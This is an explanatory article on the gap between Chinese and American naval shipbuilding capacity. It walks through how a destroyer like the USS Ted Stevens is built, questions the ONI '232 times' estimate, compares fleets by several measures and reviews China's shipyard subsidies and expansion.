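# Chinese and American shipbuilding capacity, and whether AI could close the gap quickly

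## How a warship is built

A shipyard assembles steel plate, pipe, cable and bought-in machinery into a working ship. Its yearly output depends on its docks, cranes, workshops, workers and suppliers as much as on its engineers. China has far more of all these than the United States, and one much-quoted estimate puts its shipbuilding capacity at 232 times that of the United States. How much AI could narrow that gap depends on how much faster thinking would speed up the building of a navy, which also needs docks, steel and welders.

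Whether AI could close the gap quickly depends on which stages of building a warship consist of thinking and which consist of cutting, lifting, joining and testing. One recent example is the USS Ted Stevens, a 155-metre Arleigh Burke-class destroyer that Ingalls Shipbuilding built in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The US Navy commissioned it, or formally took it into service, in Whittier, Alaska, on October 3, 2026 (Naval News, *U.S. Navy Commissions Flight III Destroyer USS Ted Stevens (DDG 128)*, 2026).

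### From concept to work instructions

A ship begins as a statement of what the buyer wants it to do. In commercial shipbuilding, that statement can be short. The oil company Chevron starts with five to ten pages of requirements, according to *Navy Shipbuilding* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The shipbuilder responds with 50 to 100 pages of more detailed requirements, and by the time they sign a contract, the specification is 500 to 1,000 pages long.

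Design then proceeds in three stages. Basic design sets the steel structure and the shape of the hull. Functional design routes the systems that run through the whole ship, such as electricity, water and ventilation. Detail design, which some yards call production design, turns the resulting three-dimensional model into installation drawings, schedules and lists of materials for the people who will build each part.

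All this work needs engineers and software, but almost no space. It also needs information that only equipment suppliers can provide. Designers have to know how much room, power and cooling water each generator or pump will take before they can settle the design of the compartment around it. Even with a faster design tool, they would still have to wait for that information.

Ted Stevens needed less design work than a new type of ship would. It is the 78th ship of its class, according to *Keel Authenticated for Future USS Ted Stevens* (2022) by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys the Navy's ships. The class's original design dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s. For the current version, Flight III, the Navy limited new technology to four systems needed for a more powerful radar. A navy pays for most of a design once per class, but it pays for welding on every ship.

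### Steel, blocks and outfitting

Ingalls cut the first 100 tons of steel for the destroyer DDG 128 in April 2020, which the yard counts as the start of fabrication, according to Marine Link's *Ingalls Begins Fabrication of New US Navy Destroyer DDG 128* (2020). Cutting requires a stock of plate, covered floor space and heavy machines. Computers already guide much of the work. GAO's *Best Practices* (2009) describes automated cutters, lasers that mark the plates from the digital design, and robots that keep the pieces accurate enough to avoid rework.

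Welders then join the pieces into blocks, each of which forms all or part of a compartment, such as an engine room or a storeroom. They build many blocks upside down so that fitters can lower equipment into them instead of hoisting it to the ceiling, and welders can work downwards instead of overhead. Bath Iron Works in Maine, the other yard that builds these destroyers, assembles each ship from more than 20 large units, some of them complete slices from the keel to the main deck. Cranes turn over the units that were built upside down, according to a local marker reproduced in Historical Marker Project's *A General Dynamics Company*.

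Before a block leaves the workshop, workers install as much of its contents as they can, such as pipes, cable trays, ladders and brackets for machinery. Shipbuilders call this outfitting, and it takes up a surprising amount of space in a yard. The headings in FMI's *US Naval shipbuilding benchmarking* (2016) show some of what a yard needs besides welding halls: a pipe shop, a machine shop, sheet-metal and electrical shops, general warehousing, and separate storage for large and heavy items. Each shop has its own trade, and pipefitters cannot do the work of electricians.

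The same job generally takes longer the later in construction it is done. Shipbuilders use a rule of thumb, the "1-3-8 rule", which GAO heard on its visits to yards. A job that takes one hour in a workshop takes three hours once the steel panels have become a block, and eight hours once the block is part of the ship. By then workers have to carry tools and parts through finished doorways and work around installed machinery. The numbers vary between yards and tend to rise as ships become more complex and tightly packed.

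If a set of piping jobs would take 1,000 hours in the workshop and eight times as long on the assembled ship, doing 80% of the work in the workshop and the rest on the ship would take 2,400 hours. If late drawings or valves pushed the split to half and half, the same jobs would take 4,500 hours. Better planning, with or without AI, could save physical labor here, provided that the parts arrive on time.

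### Joining the ship and getting it into the water

Wheeled transporters carry the finished blocks to the assembly site, and gantry cranes lift them into position. The yard usually starts at the bottom, near the middle, and works outwards and up. Shipbuilders still call the first step keel laying, though today it generally means setting down the first large group of blocks. Engines, propeller shafts and other heavy machinery go in at this stage because they need the big overhead cranes. The Navy held the keel ceremony for Ted Stevens on March 9, 2022, 23 months after the first steel was cut.

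Shipyards often assemble a ship in a dry dock, a basin or floating platform that workers can empty of water. The traditional kind, a graving dock, is a concrete-lined basin beside the sea with a gate at one end. The yard builds the ship on supports on the dock floor, then opens valves to flood the dock and tows the ship out. A floating dock is a large U-shaped pontoon with tanks. Filling the tanks sinks the platform so that a ship can float on or off, and pumping them out raises the platform and lifts the ship out of the water. Floating docks can be moved, and a yard can buy one second-hand.

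A slipway needs neither gates nor pumps. It is a sloping berth from which the finished hull slides into the water, backwards or sideways.

Many modern yards build ships on flat ground and move them to a dock only when they are ready to float, a method called land-level transfer. Bath's facility has three building positions side by side, with towers alongside that supply workers with materials and services, according to Marine Link. When Bath launched the first ship of the Zumwalt class, the Navy's largest destroyer, the move onto a floating dock began on a Friday and the ship was afloat by late Monday, gCaptain's *First Zumwalt Class Stealth Destroyer Launched in Maine* reported. Ingalls also uses this method. Railcars carried Ted Stevens from land to the dock, according to Ingalls' parent company, HII (2023). NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Launches Future USS Ted Stevens* (2023) dates the announcement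 of the launch to August 15, 2023.

A yard can launch a destroyer with a few days of dock time. The building position on land is scarcer because a ship occupies it for much longer. About 17 months passed between the keel ceremony and the launch of the destroyer Ted Stevens.

### After the launch

Much work remains after a warship is launched. Tugs bring it to a quay, where workers complete the outfitting and start up the main machinery. Ted Stevens's equipment included the SPY-6 air and missile defense radar and the Aegis combat system, which links sensors and weapons. Outside contractors may build this equipment, but the yard has to install, cable and cool it and prove that it works with everything else on board. At this stage the yard mainly needs electricians, software specialists and test engineers, and the ship needs quay space and shore power more than cranes.

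Shipyards launch ships at very different stages of completion. One South Korean yard that GAO visited typically launches ships about 95% complete. A European cruise ship builder sometimes launches at about 50%, because it can efficiently slide whole cabins into the ship at the pier. Most yards told GAO that launching a ship less complete than planned is a mistake, since work generally costs more once the ship is afloat.

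The Navy picks a warship's crew 12 to 18 months before delivery, and a first group moves to the yard about a year before delivery, according to Nagle's *Milestones in Ship Construction*. The ship then goes through trials, first at the dock and then at sea. The destroyer Ted Stevens completed its builder's and acceptance trials in November 2025, with Navy inspectors overseeing the last of them. The teams tested propulsion, navigation, radar and combat systems, among other systems, according to ExecutiveBiz's *HII Hands Over Flight III Destroyer Ted Stevens to Navy*. The Navy accepted the ship on December 29, according to *Hải quân Mỹ đẩy mạnh sản xuất tàu khu trục*, from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức.

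Ted Stevens took almost 69 months from first steel to delivery, including more than 28 months after launch. The dates do not separate working time from waiting time, so they cannot show how much of that period a better schedule would have saved. They do show that the ship did not mainly need a dock or a crane during the last two years or more before delivery.

The ship left the yard on May 8, 2026, according to El Cronista's *Navy commissions new U.S.-built warship*, and entered service almost five months later. GAO notes that Navy ships commonly go through more tests, trials and even construction between delivery and joining the fleet.

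### Which yards do what

Private companies build all new US Navy ships. In his testimony for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs*, Labs (2026) names eight private shipyards that build most Navy and Coast Guard ships. The government owns four public shipyards, in Maine, Virginia, Washington state and Hawaii, which build no new ships but do nearly all the maintenance on nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

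Shipyards cannot easily take over each other's work, so an empty berth at a yard that makes supply ships does not help the submarine program. Among American yards, only Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia can assemble a nuclear-powered carrier. Only Newport News and Electric Boat, which has yards in Connecticut and Rhode Island, can build nuclear submarines.

### Three kinds of ton

Comparisons of shipbuilding output use several units with similar names. Gross tonnage, the usual one for merchant ships, measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight. It overstates the work done by yards that build big, simple ships. An oil tanker or bulk carrier is mostly empty space for cargo, while a cruise ship or gas carrier has much more equipment for its size. Compensated gross tonnage corrects for this by adjusting the volume for the work each type of ship requires.

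CBO measures warships by lightship displacement, the weight of the ship without crew, stores, ammunition or fuel. To estimate each year's work, Labs spreads that weight evenly over the ship's build time, which he counts from the year Congress authorizes the ship. A 7,600-ton destroyer with a seven-year schedule therefore adds 1,086 tons to each of the seven years. Lightship tons can't be converted into gross tonnage at a fixed rate, because lightship displacement measures weight and gross tonnage measures volume.

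### Why slow building fills a yard

One piece of arithmetic connects all these stages to the size of a shipyard. When a yard starts and finishes ships at the same steady rate,

ships in progress = ships started per year × years each ship takes.

The average number of ships under construction equals the number started each year multiplied by the years each takes to build, a relationship known as Little's law. If the Navy starts two submarines a year and each takes six years, 12 are in progress at any moment. If each takes ten years, which is roughly the current figure, 20 are in progress. The Navy orders and receives submarines at the same rate in both cases, but in the second the industry has eight more to house, staff and supply with parts. The crowding can slow the work further.

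The Navy bought two attack submarines a year for most of the past decade, but Labs puts actual production over the past two years at 1.1 a year. At those rates, the number of submarines in progress grows by almost one a year.

At the other extreme, Samsung Heavy Industries in South Korea finishes about 50 ships a year and has about 50 under construction at any time, according to GAO, so by the same rule each takes about a year. These are tankers, container ships and gas carriers, which are much simpler than a submarine. Even so, if each took ten years, Samsung would need room for 500 to finish as many each year.

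The rule also gives the strongest argument for using AI in a yard that cannot quickly add docks. Cutting the build time of a submarine from ten years to six would have the same effect as adding room for eight boats. But the time has to be saved after construction begins, because a ship that is still on order takes up no space in the yard. CBO measures build time from authorization, so its figures include years before construction. When Ingalls delivered Ted Stevens, it had four more destroyers under construction and another seven in early planning and purchasing of materials. Shortening the paperwork for those seven would bring them forward without freeing any building positions.

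The same arithmetic applies to docks, using the years a ship spends in the dock instead of its whole build time. The container ship Emma Maersk took 32 months from contract to delivery, but its Danish yard, working three shifts, assembled it in 45 days. At that pace one dock could in principle take eight such hulls a year, if the workshops could supply finished blocks fast enough. A warship would take longer to assemble because it has far more packed into its hull.

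## How large the gap between Chinese and American shipbuilding is

### The 2023 slide

The estimate that China has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity comes from one briefing slide by the Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI), which studies foreign navies for the US Navy. Trevithick published the slide in July 2023, in *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China’s 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*, after the Navy confirmed that it was genuine. The slide puts the yearly capacity of China's shipyards at about 23.25 million tons and that of American yards at less than 100,000. Because 100,000 is an upper limit for American capacity, the ratio is at least 232.

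The article gives the Chinese figure as "23,250,000 million tons". The word "million" is a mistake, since only 23,250,000 tons produces the ratio of 232.

China's yards completed 39 million gross tons of merchant ships in 2011, up from 1 million in 1996, according to *China Naval Modernization*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The slide's figure of 23.25 million gross tons is well below the 2011 total, so it looks more like a recent year's output than a limit on what Chinese yards could build.

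A Navy spokesperson told Trevithick that ONI had used public sources: commercial shipbuilding data, the US Navy's long-range plans and projections of China's fleet. The spokesperson said the slide offered context and trends and was "not intended as a deep-dive" into China's commercial shipbuilding industry.

The slide also estimates the naval share of each country's shipbuilding revenue at over 70% in China and apparently 95% in the United States, though the US number is hard to read. It is unclear how ONI calculated these shares. They cannot be applied to tonnage because a warship costs far more per ton than a bulk carrier, and naval work can therefore bring in much of a yard's revenue while adding little to its tonnage. Seventy percent of China's 23.25 million gross tons would be more than 16 million gross tons of warships a year, while its largest warship displaces about 80,000 tonnes.

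The ratio of 232 therefore mainly compares a very large merchant shipbuilding industry with a very small one. Marina Civil's *The Growth of China's Navy* (2026), an analysis reposted on a maritime news site, accepts that the difference in capacity is real but argues that the number of warships a country gets does not rise linearly with capacity. Engines, sensors, weapons and computers can all delay a warship even when a dock is available. The navy also has to pay for the ship, crew it and run it for decades.

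Merchant capacity still has military uses. According to the slide, the yards that build China's surface warships also build commercial ships, and more than 50 Chinese dry docks are physically large enough for an aircraft carrier. CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, published in June 2024, argues that this industry would let China repair and replace ships much faster than the United States in a war that lasted more than a few weeks. According to Marina Civil's analysis, however, warships take so long to build that the ships already in service or close to it may matter far more than the capacity to build new ones.

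The disagreement is largely about how long a war would last. The destroyer Ted Stevens took almost 69 months from first steel to delivery. Even if a yard built a ship in half that time, one started on the first day of a short war would not be ready before the war ended. Repairs are quicker, so spare docks could matter much sooner.

### What American yards build for the Navy

CBO's figures show how much the choice of unit matters. Labs puts US naval tonnage under construction in 2024 at 123,000 long tons, which is more than the slide's whole figure for American shipbuilding. The two numbers do not contradict each other, because CBO weighs ships and ONI measured their volume. (A long ton is 2,240 pounds, slightly more than a metric tonne.)

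CBO's figure for tonnage "under construction" is a yearly flow, not the stock of half-built ships. Labs divides each ship's weight across years, so the weight is counted only once. If the Navy ordered the same ships every year and the yards delivered them on time, the series would equal the tonnage delivered each year.

That flow grew by 80% between 2014 and 2024, from 68,000 to 123,000 tons. Combat ship tonnage rose from 47,000 to 78,000. The rest, supply and support ships, more than doubled from 21,000 to 45,000 tons. Labs notes that such ships tend to be large but not necessarily difficult to build.

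CBO calculates each year's work from orders and schedules, so the rise measures how much more work the Navy has given its shipyards, not how much more they have finished. The Navy had 271 ships in 2015 and 291 in May 2026.

### Surface warships

Labs gives no matching series for China, which does not publish its shipbuilding plans. Analysts outside the country instead count ships, often from satellite images, when a yard launches them or when the navy commissions them.

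Much of China's early growth came from small ships. According to World Economic Forum (2018), an article by researchers at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, China had launched 28 corvettes of one type since 2014. Corvettes are among the smallest seagoing warships. These displaced about 1,300 tonnes each, so the 28 together weighed less than half as much as one large aircraft carrier. Even so, all the naval ships China launched in those four years or so together outweighed the entire French navy.

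CSIS found that by mid-2024 China was operating 23 destroyers launched in the previous ten years, compared with 11 for the United States. China had also launched eight cruisers since 2017, while the United States had launched none since 2016. The Chinese cruisers are Type 055 ships of about 13,000 tons, which China calls destroyers and the US Navy often calls cruisers.

According to CSIS, about 70% of China's 234 warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25% of America's 219. That is roughly 164 Chinese ships and 55 American ones, a ratio of three to one. A corvette and an aircraft carrier each count as one ship in this comparison.

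The gap was much wider in 2025. The US Navy commissioned two warships, not counting supply ships, according to CDR Salamander (2025), in *Who is Planning for War*: the attack submarine Iowa and the Pierre, a small, fast littoral combat ship. China commissioned nine large ships, not counting frigates and submarines. Seven were Type 052D destroyers and one was an amphibious assault ship of around 35,000 tonnes, which carries helicopters and landing craft, according to The Tribune's *China’s frenzied naval shipbuilding continues apace*. The ninth was the aircraft carrier Fujian, commissioned in November.

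*China Type 003 Fleet Update*, a database entry, gives Fujian's displacement as approximately 80,000 tonnes. If each destroyer weighs about as much as the 7,600-ton ship in CBO's worked example, the nine ships together weigh roughly 168,000 tonnes. But carriers are delivered too rarely to count one in full in a single year. Spreading Fujian's weight over its roughly eight years of visible construction, much as CBO would, reduces the total to about 98,000 tonnes.

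CBO's figure for American combat ships in 2024, 78,000 long tons, is about 79,000 tonnes. On this estimate, China's yearly output of warships was between 1.2 and 2.1 times America's. The comparison is rough because published displacements often include fuel and stores, which CBO leaves out. That inflates the Chinese figure, while the missing frigates and submarines lower it. CBO's figure also covers work that American yards were scheduled to do, and the two warships that the Navy commissioned in 2025 weighed far less than 79,000 tonnes. No plausible correction would bring the ratio close to 232.

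China has continued to add large surface ships in 2026. In March it announced two more Type 055 destroyers, bringing its total to ten, according to Naval Technology's *China commissions two new Type 055 guided missile destroyers*. Army Recognition's *China commissions 35th Type 052D destroyer* reports that China has commissioned about 35 of those ships since 2014. The US Navy expected to add two destroyers and an amphibious assault ship during 2026. One of the destroyers, Ted Stevens, joined the fleet in October.

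### Submarines

The gap is much narrower for nuclear-powered submarines, which China has only recently begun to launch faster than the United States. Between 2021 and 2025, China launched ten, totaling 79,000 tonnes, while the United States launched seven, totaling 55,000 tonnes, according to an IISS count reported in Breaking Defense's *China's nuclear submarine production rate surpasses that of US* (2026). China led by a factor of 1.4 in both number and tonnage.

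In the five years before that, the United States launched seven nuclear submarines and China launched three, according to Deccan Herald's *China building submarines faster than US*. That brings the totals for the decade to 14 American submarines, weighing about 110,500 tonnes, and 13 Chinese submarines, weighing about 102,000 tonnes.

The Chinese numbers are estimates. IISS inferred two of the launches partly by counting ballistic missile submarines in satellite images and allowing for others that were on patrol or under cover. It also believes China has launched nine Type 093B missile submarines since 2022. But Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, who heads ONI, told Congress's US-China commission in March 2026 that China had launched "at least six" of an expected eight (Brookes 2026, *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes*). If six is right, China's lead over the seven American launches nearly disappears.

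A launched submarine may also be far from ready for service. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military confirms that the first boat of the new Zhou class sank at a pier while preparing for sea trials (Erickson, 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*).

Most Chinese submarines still run on diesel and batteries. Brookes counts more than 50 of these in a fleet of over 60, along with six nuclear attack submarines, six ballistic missile submarines and at least two nuclear guided-missile submarines. He says investment at three shipyards has more than doubled China's submarine-building capacity, and that the country previously finished less than one nuclear submarine a year. ONI expects about 70 submarines by 2027 and up to 80 by 2035, about half of them nuclear-powered.

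That would give China around 40 nuclear submarines in 2035. The US Navy expects to have 54 attack submarines that year, according to Labs, in addition to its ballistic missile submarines. China is gaining quickly, but it started far behind. CSIS counted 12 Chinese nuclear submarines in 2024 and 66 American ones.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) thinks noise limits China's submarine force more than numbers do, because noisy boats are easier to track. But the public comparison it relies on comes from a 2009 report by the US Office of Naval Intelligence, and the newest Chinese boats have changes intended to make them quieter.

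### Aircraft carriers

China has three aircraft carriers and the United States has 11. China's third, Fujian, entered service on November 5, 2025, about eight years after the first signs of its construction, according to Naval News' *Chinese Navy Takes Aircraft Carrier Fujian Into Active Service In Hainan*.

The Pentagon's 2025 report says that China aims to produce six more aircraft carriers by 2035, for a total of nine. Army Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025) took this to mean that China would have nine by then. Marina Civil's analysis calls that far-fetched and notes that the Pentagon's wording is vague.

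Fujian's history supports the doubt. At eight years per ship, all six carriers would have to be under construction by the end of 2027 to be in service by the end of 2035. In January 2026 the same analysis listed two possible candidates: a suspected nuclear-powered carrier in early assembly at Dalian and a conventional one rumored to be in fabrication in Shanghai. China could meet the target by building faster or at more yards. The target is easier if "produce" means launch, though even six launches are unlikely according to Marina Civil's analysis.

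### Fleet sizes and projections

The most common comparison of the two navies counts battle force ships, the types that the US Navy includes in its official fleet size, from aircraft carriers to supply ships. The US Office of Naval Intelligence has counted China's fleet by the same rules.

On this count the US Navy led by 318 ships to 210 in 2000, and by 271 to 255 in 2015. By 2020 China was ahead by 360 to 296, according to the Congressional Research Service's regularly updated report *China Naval Modernization*. Official counts for the same year differ a little. ONI's slide gives China 355 ships in 2020, and the Pentagon's report that year gave it 350.

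The slide projects 475 Chinese ships in 2035 against 305 to 317 American ones, a ratio of 1.5 or 1.6 to one. The Pentagon has lowered its nearer-term projections of China's fleet more than once. Congressional Research Service (2022) quoted an estimate of 420 ships by 2025 and 460 by 2030. *China Naval Modernization* (2023) gave 400 and 440, and *China Naval Modernization* (2024) gave 395 and 435. China's fleet was still growing, from about 340 ships in 2021 to more than 370, but more slowly than the Pentagon had first expected.

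Officials have not confirmed whether China reached 395 ships. Geopolitical Monitor's *China's PLA Navy Comes of Age* notes that 2025 passed without an official count, and it puts the US total at 291 ships in May 2026. The newest official estimates, from December 2025 and March 2026, cover carriers and submarines.

The US Navy's plans for its own fleet have also proved too high. In December 2016 it set a goal of 355 ships, which Congress made national policy a year later. If the slide is right, China had 355 ships by 2020. Labs says the US Navy's goals over more than 20 years have ranged from 306 crewed ships to 381, the latest. Its present fleet is smaller than the lowest of those goals. CBO estimates that the fleet would exceed 300 ships today if yards still built ships as fast as they did before 2010.

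This record is a reason to treat the slide's 2035 figures for both countries with care. The U.S. Navy's 2025 plan projects 294 ships in 2030 and 378 in 2040, but reaching those numbers depends on Congress funding the whole plan and the yards delivering on time.

### What a count of ships leaves out

CSIS used a stricter count than the official one, including only crewed ships over 1,000 tonnes that are armed with missiles or torpedoes. This excluded supply ships and about 80 small Chinese missile boats, and narrowed China's lead to 15 ships, with 234 against 219 for the United States. China's total still includes 22 corvettes that its navy had handed to the coast guard.

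The two fleets differ by 15 ships in total but have very different mixes of ships. The United States had 73 destroyers to China's 42, while China had far more frigates and corvettes. American ships are also much larger on average. Aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships account for about 90% of the American lead in total displacement, so the value of that lead depends heavily on how useful carriers would be in a war between two navies. Analysts disagree about that because China has built long-range missiles to attack carriers.

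Modern warships fire many of their missiles from vertical launch cells, which are tubes set into the hull. In 2024 the US Navy had about 9,900 cells and China had about 4,200. Twenty years earlier, the American fleet had 222 times as many as China's. CSIS calculated that China would pull ahead by 2027 if the trend continued, but this projection isn't based on a count of ships on order. Both navies also fire missiles from aircraft and other kinds of launcher.

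China's fleet is much newer than America's, though newer ships are not necessarily better. In 2020, the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) judged that Chinese warships were in many cases comparable to American ones in design and materials. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well the crews and weapons would perform, because China's navy has no recent combat experience.

The Congressional Research Service calls the number of ships a "one-dimensional measure" that is more useful for following trends than for comparing strength. CSIS gives the number more weight, citing a study in which the larger fleet won 25 of 28 historical wars and a set of war games in which China lost 52 major surface warships and still had more left than the United States. But China would lose its lead in ships if Japan or South Korea fought alongside the United States.

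### The ratios side by side

A ratio above 1 means China is ahead. The figure for ships launched after 2010 comes from CSIS's percentages. The Chinese total for 2025 is a minimum.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shipbuilding capacity, gross tons (2023 slide) | 23.25 million | under 100,000 | over 232 | Trevithick |
| Warships commissioned in 2025 | at least 9 | 2 | at least 4.5 | The Tribune, Naval News, CDR Salamander |
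| Warships launched after 2010, in service in 2024 | about 164 | about 55 | 3.0 | CSIS |
| Destroyers launched in the ten years to 2024 | 23 | 11 | 2.1 | CSIS |
| Battle force ships projected for 2035 | 475 | 305–317 | 1.5–1.6 | Trevithick |
| Displacement of nuclear submarines launched 2021–25, tonnes | 79,000 | 55,000 | 1.4 | Breaking Defense |
| Battle force ships, latest official Chinese count and US total in August 2024 | over 370 | 296 | 1.3 | Congressional Research Service |
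| Warships over 1,000 tonnes, 2024 | 234 | 219 | 1.1 | CSIS |
| Nuclear submarines launched 2016–25 | 13 | 14 | 0.9 | Breaking Defense, Deccan Herald |
| Destroyers in service, 2024 | 42 | 73 | 0.6 | CSIS |
| Vertical launch cells, 2024 | about 4,200 | about 9,900 | 0.4 | CSIS |
| Aircraft carriers in service, late 2025 | 3 | 11 | 0.3 | Naval News, Army Times |
| Nuclear submarines in service, 2024 | 12 | 66 | 0.2 | CSIS |

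## How China built its shipyards

Chinese yards produced less than 5% of the world's merchant tonnage in 2000 and more than 53% by 2025, according to *Charting a New Course*, Funaiole's (2026) testimony to a House subcommittee. Some of the yards that grew this way also build warships, so the navy's present capacity owes much to the effort to sell tankers, bulk carriers and container ships.

### State targets and a rush of new yards

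In 2002 Zhu Rongji, then China's premier, visited the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), one of the country's two big state shipbuilding groups. He said China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilding country by 2015. A national plan the following year proposed three shipbuilding bases, around the Bohai Sea in the north, Shanghai in the east and Guangdong in the south.

In 2006 the government set yearly production goals of 15 million deadweight tons by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. (Deadweight tonnage is the weight of cargo, fuel and stores that a ship can carry.) The yards met both goals several years early. China became the largest builder by compensated gross tonnage in 2009, six years ahead of Zhu's target date (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, *Industrial Policy Implementation*, 2025).

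Twelve provinces also named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006–2010, and Jiangsu, north of Shanghai, set up dedicated banks to finance its yards. The number of active yards in China rose from 46 in 2000 to 296 in 2010, according to *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025). In the boom years, more than 30 yards opened in China annually, while Japan and South Korea each averaged between one and two.

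### What the subsidies cost and what they bought

Ship prices rose steeply from 2003 to 2008, so some of these yards would have opened without any help. No complete record of the subsidies exists, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them from how the yards behaved.

The economists combined data on orders and deliveries at Chinese, Japanese and South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014 with the accounts of Chinese yards. In their model, a yard takes on work until the cost of building one more ton roughly equals the price it can get. They estimated how that cost depended on a yard's equipment, its order book and the price of steel. If Chinese yards built more after 2006 than these factors could explain, the economists attributed the difference to subsidies. They applied similar reasoning to decisions to invest in a yard or open a new one.

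The estimated production subsidy for 2006–2008 was 2,100 yuan per compensated gross ton, or 14–18% of the average price. The estimated subsidy for opening a yard was larger, ranging from 51% of the cost in Liaoning, in the northeast, to 64% in Jiangsu. The average entrant paid about 2.5 billion yuan, or about $360 million at the study's exchange rate.

The economists then simulated the industry from 2006 to 2050 with each subsidy switched on or off. They measured the return as

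return = extra lifetime profit of Chinese yards ÷ cost of the subsidies.

A return below 100% means that the subsidies cost more than the yards gained.

| Type of subsidy | Examples | Estimated total, 2006–2013 (billion yuan) | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, faster licensing | 431 | 32% |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to buyers | 156 | 50% |
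| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax relief | 37 | 74% |
| All three | | 624 (about $91 billion) | 18% (used together) |

The combination did worse than any single subsidy because help with entry attracted small, high-cost yards, and the other subsidies then kept them in business. The timing was also poor, since about 90% of the support came in 2006–2008, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. In a separate simulation, production and investment subsidies returned 38% during the boom and 70% when the government spent the same amount during the slump that followed.

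Most of the $91 billion is the estimated value of easier entry into the industry, part of which came from simpler paperwork rather than cash. The method also attributes to policy any fall in costs that the model does not otherwise account for. The economists' direct comparison of Chinese yards with Japanese and South Korean ones did support their estimates of production subsidies. Funaiole and colleagues cite another estimate, of at least $132 billion for 2010–2018, but it includes support for shipping companies and consists mainly of favorable loans from state banks. The two totals overlap in time, so adding them would count some support twice.

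The program was wasteful if its purpose was profit, but it was much more effective at creating shipyards. In the simulation, 143 yards opened between 2006 and 2013 with the subsidies, compared with 64 without them, and investment was 80 billion yuan instead of 33 billion. China's share of the world market was 42% higher than it would otherwise have been, though about 70% of its extra output displaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built. The 18% return also excludes the value of warships. Since China had military reasons to want a large industry, a poor return for shipyard owners does not show that the policy failed to meet the government's goals.

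### The slump and the mergers

Ship prices collapsed after the financial crisis of 2008. Deliveries kept rising until 2011 because yards were working through old orders, and then fell sharply. In 2009 the government stopped accepting applications for new yards, although builders could finish projects it had already approved.

From 2014 the Chinese government directed support to a "White List" of approved yards. By 2016 these yards handled about 90% of Chinese deliveries, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security website. The government's choice of yards was questionable, since only 31 of the 56 yards that Barwick and colleagues' model ranked as most profitable were on its list, which favored state-owned firms. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

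Some companies took over existing docks. The Chinese firm Hengli Heavy, for example, acquired a full production line that the South Korean company STX Shipbuilding had set up in Dalian, a port in Liaoning. A company that buys such a yard does not have to wait for docks and workshops to be built, but it still needs workers, suppliers and orders.

Navy contracts helped the state yards through the slump. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that one aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. At the thirteen state-owned yards that built both naval and merchant ships, deliveries of both rose several-fold between 2006 and 2013, and naval deliveries seem to have accelerated after the crisis. Barwick and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because data on Chinese warships are scarce.

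In 2019 the government merged the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) with its main domestic rival, the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation. The two had been separate companies for twenty years. The combined group kept the CSSC name and had $120 billion in assets. It produces about 40% of China's merchant tonnage and owns the yards that build nearly all of the navy's modern ships.

### Changxing Island

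The largest concentration of new construction is on Changxing Island, at the mouth of the Yangtze near Shanghai. Jiangnan Shipyard opened its present site there in 2008 and had enlarged it by 64% by 2018, according to CNN's *Major Chinese shipyard rapidly expands in size amid military buildup* (2018). The commercial area alone had four dry docks and eleven piers in 2018, according to CSIS's *Analysis of Jiangnan Shipyard*, which used ten satellite images from that year.

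Jiangnan built the carrier Fujian here. Workers assembled its hull sections in a new facility and moved them to a dry dock about two kilometers away. Satellite images analyzed by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation show that most had arrived by October 2020. The dock had previously held a container ship for the French company CMA CGM, according to CSIS's *In the Shadow of Warships*. CSIS's *Tracking China's Third Aircraft Carrier* describes a new basin for finishing the carrier after launch, with a 930-meter quay on one side and another of at least 350 meters under construction opposite.

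The carrier Fujian entered service 17 years after the yard opened. China had to design the ship, decide to pay for it and gain experience with two earlier carriers, both from the Dalian yard. A lack of docks cannot explain most of those 17 years, since Fujian's yard was already building very large merchant ships.

CSSC is moving a second yard, Hudong-Zhonghua, to the island from elsewhere in Shanghai, at a cost of $2.6 billion. Construction began on January 4, 2021. The first phase covers 2.1 square kilometers and includes a dry dock and a basin. Workers reportedly poured the base of the dock in October 2022, and by April 2023 satellite images showed a dock about 650 meters long and 94 meters wide, according to CSIS's *Changxing Island*.

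By August 2024 a dry dock on Changxing held the hull of a Type 076, a new, very large amphibious assault ship, according to Marine Link's *China will use its shipyards in future conflicts to defeat the US* (2024). If this was the new dock, it went from bare ground to holding a large warship in 43 months or less. That is fast, but CSSC was relocating a working shipyard that already had managers, suppliers and a full order book. Funaiole and colleagues described the move as nearly complete in early 2025, about four years after it began.

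CSSC is also spending $2.3 billion on its Longxue base in Guangzhou. When finished, the base should be able to build 10 million deadweight tons of ships a year, about two-thirds of Japan's output in 2023.

### The nuclear submarine yard at Huludao

The Bohai shipyard at Huludao, on the coast northeast of Beijing, opened in 1954 with a small slipway. In the 1960s it gained a building hall with four submarine bays and a graving dock, and work on China's first nuclear submarine began in November 1968.

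Merchant shipbuilding came later. Between 2003 and 2007, during the boom, the yard added two graving docks and a fitting-out quay. It reclaimed about 0.75 square kilometers of land from the sea between 2008 and 2015. Builders started on new submarine halls there in 2015 and completed the first stage in 2019. By 2024 the expansion had added 20 submarine bays.

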